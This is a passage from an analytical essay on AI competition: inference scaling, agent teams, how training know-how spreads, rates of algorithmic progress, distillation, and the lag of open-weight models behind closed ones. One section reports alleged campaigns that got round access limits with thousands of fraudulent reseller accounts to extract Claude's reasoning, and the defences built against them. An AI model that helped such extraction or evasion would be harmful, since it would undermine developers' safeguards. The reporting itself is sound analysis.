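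Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), before reasoning models became common. On a benchmark of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Fogelson and colleagues describe the usual pattern as

ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^b

where pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two DeepSeek results gives about 32% after 10 attempts and just under 50% after 100. It rises more slowly than the formula for a single problem because problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, and the ones that remain are harder.

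These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the owner needs a way to recognise the correct one. Software tests can often do this, and an exploit can be checked by trying it. There may be no such test for a business plan or a medical diagnosis. Brown and colleagues found that two common substitutes, taking the most frequent answer and having another model score the answers, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reports that agents often produce a good solution among their parallel attempts but fail to choose it.

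Even a fairly accurate check can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the check accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 10 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct, and making a million attempts would not change that percentage.

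Some tasks have no single correct answer, only better and worse ones, such as packing shapes into the smallest space. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when A and B attempt such a task by the same method, A's odds of winning equal the ratio of A's attempts to B's. If A makes ten attempts and B makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so A has the best one with probability 10/11. On the Elo scale, making ten times as many attempts always gains 400 points, however the scores are distributed.

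If A and B compete and only the best solution counts, A's odds of winning can be exactly proportional to its compute, even though its solution may be barely better than B's. This holds only if solutions can be scored reliably and attempts are independent and each use the same amount of compute. It doesn't cover contests in which each side needs only one adequate solution.

Liu and colleagues used this rule to judge whether agents learn anything useful from working longer. They gave four agent systems, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 100 million tokens for each of 14 problems. At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting afresh. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in the combined results.

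The best use of a large token budget was therefore to run several fairly long sessions. For one packing problem, Liu and colleagues estimated that a session stopped being worth extending after 38 million tokens, so they predicted that 100 million tokens would be best split into three sessions. Three sessions did score 264 points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and has trouble abandoning it later, so starting again helps more than continuing to refine the same solution.

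Unlike the agents, expert human contestants in programming competitions made larger gains with each doubling of time. In one contest that Liu and colleagues compared directly, the top ten contestants overtook the agents within days. The comparison may be biased towards the humans, because choosing contestants by final rank favours those who improved late.

### Many agents on one task

Separate attempts repeat the same work, whereas a team divides it. How much faster a team can finish depends on how much of the job people or machines must do in sequence. If s is the sequential share and N is the number of equally fast workers, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up over one worker:

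speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job takes one worker ten hours, and two hours of that work must happen in order, ten workers still need those two hours but finish the other eight hours of work in 0.8 hours. The total is 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times faster. Even with unlimited workers, the job would take two hours.

| Share done in sequence | 10 workers | 100 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
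| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | None |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

For AI agents, the sequential part may be a long experiment, a wait for someone's approval, or a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The law assumes that the size of the job is fixed, but an actor with more agents may take on a bigger job, such as testing a hundred designs instead of ten. The sequential share of a bigger job is often smaller.

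The law also leaves out coordination. Agents have to divide the job, exchange information and combine the results, which uses tokens and can introduce mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate lines of inquiry, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task where each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Adding agents to such a task can therefore make β negative, so an actor with many chips would do better to keep most of them off the task.

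### When quantity can replace quality

So far A and B have used the same model. If B's model is weaker, can B make up the difference by running it more?

In some board games, more compute at run time can make up for less training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs to play Hex with different amounts of compute and varied how much they searched before each move. A program with ten times the training compute needed about 15 times less inference compute to play equally well. A program with less training could therefore catch up by searching more, but it had to repeat the extra search on every move, whereas training is done once. This makes the trade worthwhile for a few games but not for millions. Fogelson and colleagues also note that playing strength in these experiments eventually levelled off as inference compute grew.

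Similar trades exist for language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which smaller models beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems by making better use of inference compute, though the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort matched GPT-5.5 at medium effort on its index but cost four times as much.

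AISI's cyber results allow a rough estimate of how many more tokens an earlier model needs to match a better one. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours, and one slightly earlier model had a horizon of about 40 minutes. With 50 million, the earlier model reached about 4 hours. If its horizon rose smoothly in between, it needed about six times as many tokens to match the current models' 2-hour horizon. However, the current models reached 14 hours with 50 million tokens, and nobody has shown that the earlier model could do that with any number of tokens.

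This substitution works best when B can divide the task and easily check each part. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a strong model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 7.7% of attempts, so it has an even chance of at least one success after about nine attempts. A weak model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 0.0014% of attempts and needs about 49,000 attempts for the same chance.

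Now suppose B can check each step before moving on, and repeat it if it is wrong. The weak model then needs 1.25 tries per step on average, or about 63 for the whole task, compared with 53 for the strong model. The strong model's advantage falls from a factor of several thousand to about 1.2. Real agents are somewhere in between, because they can notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

But repetition and checking don't help if the weak model has no realistic chance at some step. A model that doesn't know a necessary fact, or never thinks of the right approach, will fail however many times it tries. AISI reports that until late 2025, many models soon stopped benefiting as their token budgets grew, because they lost track of what they had done, could not recover from failures and planned badly over long tasks. Better models, rather than more tokens, largely fixed these weaknesses.

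The toy formula treats e as a fixed number, but these results suggest it depends on the task. If the work is easy to check, a defender with ten times an attacker's compute and a somewhat weaker model may well be ahead. But extra compute may be almost useless to the side with the weaker model when only the best model can carry out the attack or defence.

### Ord's argument about who gets full-strength AI

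In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that the growing importance of inference compute has political consequences. When developers put nearly all their compute into training, a model could give close to its best answer quickly and cheaply, so anyone with access to it could use most of its capability. If the best results come from long reasoning or many attempts, users also need the compute to run the model that way, and wealthier users get better results from the same weights.

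Ord infers that releasing or stealing a model's weights would then matter less, because a small group with the weights might still be unable to run the model at full strength. The first systems to match skilled people might also have less sudden effects than many expect, because they could cost so much to run that only a few organisations would use them, and only for a few tasks.

He limits the argument to inference compute that users use after release. Developers can also use inference compute during training, by having a model reason at length, selecting its best work and training the next model to produce work of that quality directly. The new model then needs less compute to do the same thing, so the developer's large budget makes powerful AI cheaper to run for anyone who obtains the new model's weights.

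Another objection is that running a model at full strength on one task is not very expensive. In AISI's hacking tests with Irregular, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which many criminal groups could afford. AISI also points out that as the price per token falls, more people will be able to afford larger budgets. But newer models keep benefiting from more tokens. The latest models AISI tested continued to improve beyond 100 million, and one used up to a billion while rebuilding existing software from scratch. At the average price per token in the hacking tests, a billion tokens would cost about $200, and a project that needs a thousand such runs would cost about $200,000.

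For any fixed set of tasks, diminishing returns also weaken Ord's argument. Fogelson and colleagues show that when a measure has an upper limit, such as the share of problems solved, even an exponentially growing difference in inference spending leaves no permanent gap in results. The richer actor solves the problems earlier, and the poorer one eventually catches up as chips and methods improve. Solving a problem earlier still matters when the task is to find a flaw before someone else does.

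The argument that AI power is proportional to compute is stronger for the total amount of work than for a single task. A small group can run its best model at nearly full strength against a few chosen targets. It doesn't have enough compute to do the same against every hospital and water company in a country, while defenders with a thousand times the compute can examine all of them.

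## How know-how passes from one developer to another

Some developers need many times more compute than others to train an equally good model. In the toy formula, that difference is part of e. A better method gives its inventor an advantage only until others learn to use it, and how long that takes depends on the kind of knowledge and how it spreads.

### What a developer has to know

Architecture is the design of the network. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so a large model takes less computation to train and run. Data preparation means collecting text, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to use. Reasoning models also need a recipe for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The developer has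 to choose suitable tasks, score the attempts reliably, and decide what to train first.

Engineering matters more as training runs get larger. A run on tens of thousands of chips will keep failing unless engineers know how to split up the work, replace broken chips and keep the arithmetic stable. Developers also learn which ideas don't work. Papers seldom report these failures, so an outsider may spend months on ideas that the original developer has already ruled out.

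Data preparation may save more compute than architecture does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) with the 2025 recipe (OLMo 2) cut it 3.7-fold.

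Data is also easier to keep secret. Anyone with a model's weights can see its architecture, but cannot reconstruct the text it was trained on. The collections that Patel and Han used are free to download, whereas leading companies also buy and commission their own data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data. A follower can copy a filtering method from a paper in a few weeks, but would have to pay for its own collection of expert-written tasks.

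### How it spreads

Developers pass on know-how most visibly by publishing it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek developed five of them, and the other twelve came from elsewhere. Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model, released a year later. Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training, spread faster. Its inventors described it in late 2024, and by July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a version of it to train a trillion-parameter model.

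Barnett's catalogue covers only open-weight models, whose developers explain a lot about how they made them. Companies with closed models explain much less. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's architecture, its training data or the amount of compute used.

When a developer releases a model's weights, people who download them can immediately run the model and train it further, but they don't learn how to make the next one. A technical report can provide part of that knowledge. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI also published the best settings for small models, which Patel and Han used in their own experiment.

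Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers, including knowledge of failures that nobody wrote down. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked on OpenAI's scaling laws and then helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. A new company also has to raise money, buy compute and build its software, so the two years between its founding and that release are a poor measure of how fast the knowledge moved.

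Theft can transfer either a finished model or the knowledge needed to make one. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within about a week. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over roughly a year. Successful thieves have good reason to stay quiet, so nobody knows how much knowledge spreads this way.

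A developer can start distilling a competitor's model within a day of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was collecting answers from an older Claude model when Anthropic released a new one, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Developers can also find the same method independently. This is likely when they have read the same papers and use similar hardware, and more likely once a competitor has shown that an approach works. They can then search for a method they know exists, and their managers can more easily justify the cost.

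### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It kept the algorithm, training tasks and scoring method secret, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

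Competitors therefore knew what kind of training worked but had to find the recipe themselves. DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which it had published in February 2024. With GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and training compares each answer's score r_i with the scores of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores)/(standard deviation of the scores)

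Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

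So the recipe works only on a model that already solves some of the problems. Millidge (2025) similarly argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work on language models because they had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. DeepSeek had such a model, DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that simple rules supplied the scores, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running the model's code. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this with a longer recipe:

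1. Train the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with rule-based scores for correct answers, format and consistent language.
3. Let the model produce many answers, select the best, and train on a mixture of these and other material, about 800,000 examples in all.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, this time to all kinds of tasks, with another model scoring how helpful and harmless the answers are.

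DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, and neither worked well enough to keep. It published those failures too, which saved other developers some work.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after the o1 preview, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. Alibaba and Google also released experimental reasoning models before the end of 2024, so DeepSeek was not the only company able to work out how to train one.

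DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released the o1 preview. Developing R1 probably took longer than that, because DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before the o1 preview and was already working on mathematical reasoning before then. OpenAI must also have had o1 running internally for some time before the preview. The case shows that a well-equipped company already working on a problem can catch up within months of a competitor's announcement. It is less informative about a company starting from nothing.

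Distillation may have helped as well. Epoch AI thinks fast general progress makes DeepSeek's speed less mysterious, especially if DeepSeek also distilled heavily. DeepSeek's researchers described R1 in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult.

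After January 2025 nobody had to repeat the search. Anyone could download R1's weights and read most of the recipe.

### How fast the necessary compute falls

Researchers try to measure the combined effect of these improvements by calculating how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Estimates range from less than a factor of 2 to a factor of about 60.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, arrived at about 3 times a year from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters (N) and extra text (D). The effective amount of text in year Y is then

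D_eff = D × e^(g(Y − Y0))

where Y0 is a reference year and g is the rate of improvement, with a similar equation for N. The fitted rates show how quickly compute needs fell. The approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, which is plainly false.

Using their capability scale, Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.3 units a year beyond what their additional compute explained. The Llama models suggest that a developer would need about six times the compute to match one year's gain, but the estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times depending on which Llama generation is used to relate capability to compute. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models.

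The highest estimates come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several levels on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Scher measured how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach that level fell. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and an average using weights he chose was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His data cover 2023 to 2025 and include post-training and distilled models.

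Scher separates two things that people call algorithmic progress. Catching up means reaching an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier means using better methods to raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given supply of compute. Catching up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is possible. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing what old methods would have achieved with today's compute, and developers rarely run old methods at that scale. The rate of catching up is more relevant to whether followers get comparable models.

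Small samples make these rates unstable. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of about 244 million in a year. Scher's results range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000, depending on the level of capability. A commenter on his post objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were inefficient models that are easy to beat. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

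The same critic still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold over the following year. Both agreed that newer developers may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, which would make catching up look faster than it is. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they replace some training compute with inference compute that the estimates don't include.

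*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates of LLM algorithmic progress, all about 3 or 4 times a year. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on falling prices for open models. The estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

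How long a follower takes to reach the leader's current level depends heavily on the assumed rate at which compute needs fall. Suppose a developer has 1% of the leader's training compute, its compute never grows, and it learns every new method immediately. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the developer reaches that level after ln(100)/ln(r) years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Time to match the leader with 1% of its compute |
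|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models | 1.6 times | About 10 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 1.7 years |
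| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57 times | 1.1 years |

By then the leader will have a newer model. Real followers also increase their compute, so they can match an old model sooner than the table suggests.

### Why the same method can help large developers more

Most of these estimates assume that a new method saves the same percentage of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training language models with and without various improvements.

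Most improvements were small. Changing one component of a small Transformer at a time usually saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was only 7.9 times.

The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with compute, however. At a higher loss, which takes little compute to reach, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers. At a lower loss, they needed 29 times as much. A made-up example shows how this happens. If the reducible loss falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one, the compute saved by the new method is a factor proportional to

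C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute the old method would need. Suppose a/b is 0.8, and the new method is ten times as efficient at 10^19 FLOP. It is then about 40 times as efficient at 10^22 and about 160 times as efficient at 10^25. A small and a large developer can use exactly the same published method, and the large one saves a much bigger multiple of its compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured curves to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain since 2012 of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. With only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20 times.

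The largest figures depend on a long extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, so a small error in the slope would change the total considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test different data or reinforcement learning. Patel and Han found that the larger gains came from data.

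Data could even help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can store so little, while large models can learn from nearly anything useful. Very strict filtering can hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same material many times. By contrast, they argue that much of the work on architecture mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A developer that never trains a large model gets little from those improvements.

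Small developers use Transformers too, so the past gains from Transformers don't give today's large developers a secret advantage. But loss falls faster with added compute for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the same ratio of compute between two developers now produces a larger difference in loss. A follower with little compute can therefore be further behind after learning the leader's method than when both used the old one.

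Small developers also have trouble judging new ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A method can also look bad at small scale but work at large scale, so a developer without a large cluster may discard it. A technical report from a larger developer helps by showing which ideas worked at large scale.

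Even complete instructions for building a model may need rewriting for different hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes DeepSeek's effort to move its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to the one for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has to redo much of the engineering even though it already knows how its own models work.

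### How much compute it takes to invent a method

Using a method well can require far more compute than discovering it. Barnett, who, like Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. For each, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

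The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at full speed could do the same computation in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run to show they worked. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory across machines, on hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s.

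Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The experiments are getting larger, though. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the number needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware capacity grew by a factor of about 2.1. If these trends continue until 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. That would exclude many university groups, but it's less than a thousandth of the capacity that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2.

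Barnett's figures are estimates of the compute researchers used in their published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, earlier research, and later work to confirm that a method works on larger models. They also leave out post-training and everything that closed developers keep secret. Researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments, so the figures aren't strict minimums.

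Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The Transformer took few resources to invent, yet its benefits grew as developers spent more on training. Barnett counts all innovations equally, so a developer that can produce half of them might get much more or much less than half of the total improvement. A small group can make an important discovery, but if the group publishes it, larger developers will probably benefit more than the group does.

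### What distillation can transfer

A model can learn from another model's answers, which contain the results of that model's training. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

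DistilBERT's training could use the probabilities its teacher model gave to every possible token when filling a gap in a text, because the teacher's weights were available. A competitor that buys access to a closed model usually sees only the text it produces. Reasoning text is especially useful because it shows the steps as well as the answer. When DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 47% on the AIME. Distillation, which here meant training the model on R1's outputs, brought it to 72.6%.

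That comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek had already used for R1. Somebody has to train the teacher first, and as Epoch AI notes, distillation makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach but doesn't raise the highest level achieved. A student that only imitates also learns only what its developer thinks to ask the teacher about, and a small model may not have the capacity to learn all of that. The student's developer doesn't learn how to run a huge cluster or why the teacher's developer rejected other designs.

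A developer can also use a strong model as a teacher that writes tasks or grades answers for a student model's reinforcement learning. The student learns from its own successful attempts, so it could in principle surpass the teacher at some tasks. The developer would still need a good base model and enough compute to generate those attempts.

### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers from more than 16 million exchanges.

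| Company | Alleged exchanges | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies bought access from resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training examples even without access to the original reasoning. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request details and signs of the infrastructure behind them, and that in some cases other companies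 had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, the company told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

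Several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says the companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it reports only the number and purpose of the requests, not how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

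The alleged campaigns vary greatly in size. R1's third training stage used about 800,000 examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times as many, enough to make up a large part of a post-training programme. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be less than a fifth of the R1 figure. A small set of high-quality examples can have a large effect, and a company may use some exchanges for grading rather than training. Still, 150,000 exchanges are weak evidence that DeepSeek got most of its capability from Claude.

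On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation. The company says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic made it harder to move reasoning data between accounts and added an automatic filter that, it says, wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. It also closed tens of thousands of accounts and started charging persistent abusers for blocked requests.

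Anthropic estimated the improvement itself, and its estimate can't include extraction it fails to detect. The defences focus on reasoning, so distillers may still be able to use Claude's final answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has given up significant revenue by blocking customers, and that it depends on other developers and cloud companies to block the same customers.

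Anthropic's main new example was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu extracted hacking abilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the allegation is true, distillation gave those abilities to many people outside Zhipu, including attackers who could not have bought access to the original models or trained their own.

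In November Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall further behind because of the new defences. DeepSeek is reportedly already having trouble with them. However, the United States had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the loss of Claude's reasoning and how much to the loss of compute.

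## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models are available even to people no closed developer would sell access to, so the gap between them and the best closed models is a good test of whether everyone has comparable models. Several groups measured this gap in 2026, and their estimates ranged from about two to about seven months. They looked at different skills and counted from different dates, which explains much of the spread.

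### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. If the open model appeared on date D and the closed one on date T, then

lag = D − T

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for major releases between May 2024 and December 2026, using the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability across the company's tests. The index uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI, so it scores models released years apart on one scale.

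On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. When Raschka published his comparison on 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and its lag had grown to 93 days. If a better one appears 90 days after Kimi's release, the lag will have risen from 64 days to 154, with an average of 109 days, or about three and a half months. A researcher who averages over all days will therefore report a longer lag than one who looks only at release days, even with the same models and scores.

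Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier record holders on the ECI, and found an average lag of four months. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favours open models. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

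Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. Its best estimate is 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but about five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had already reached 153.5. But the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, at roughly 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini. If the 5% rule counts the two as level, the lag is measured from no earlier than 11 December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took a slight lead, and is little more than four months at most.

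All these lags measure the age of the closed models that open models now match, not how long open models will need to match today's best. In June 2026, for example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on the same index, but the 3.4-month lag does not include that gap.

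### Results from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with closed models only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The institute can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

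AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks seems to have narrowed. A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the high end of AISI's new range. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored in October what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

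In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of tests for all years, because each benchmark is designed to distinguish between the models of its time. They divide language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era they chose tests that mattered at the time, ran most of them themselves, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. That lag halved from each era to the next.

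The trend Cloutier and colleagues report rests on only two halvings across three eras, and they decided where each era began and which tests counted. Raschka's dates don't show the same steady improvement. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Both accounts could be right. Open models may copy each new kind of model faster than the last while the best closed models keep improving, so the gap to the newest one hardly changes.

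Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found two different trends in data from one company, Artificial Analysis. On the company's main index, open models' lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Across 18 of the company's measures, however, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but they had fallen moderately further behind on most other measures. By Raschka's figures, the best open model was three months behind on 3 December.

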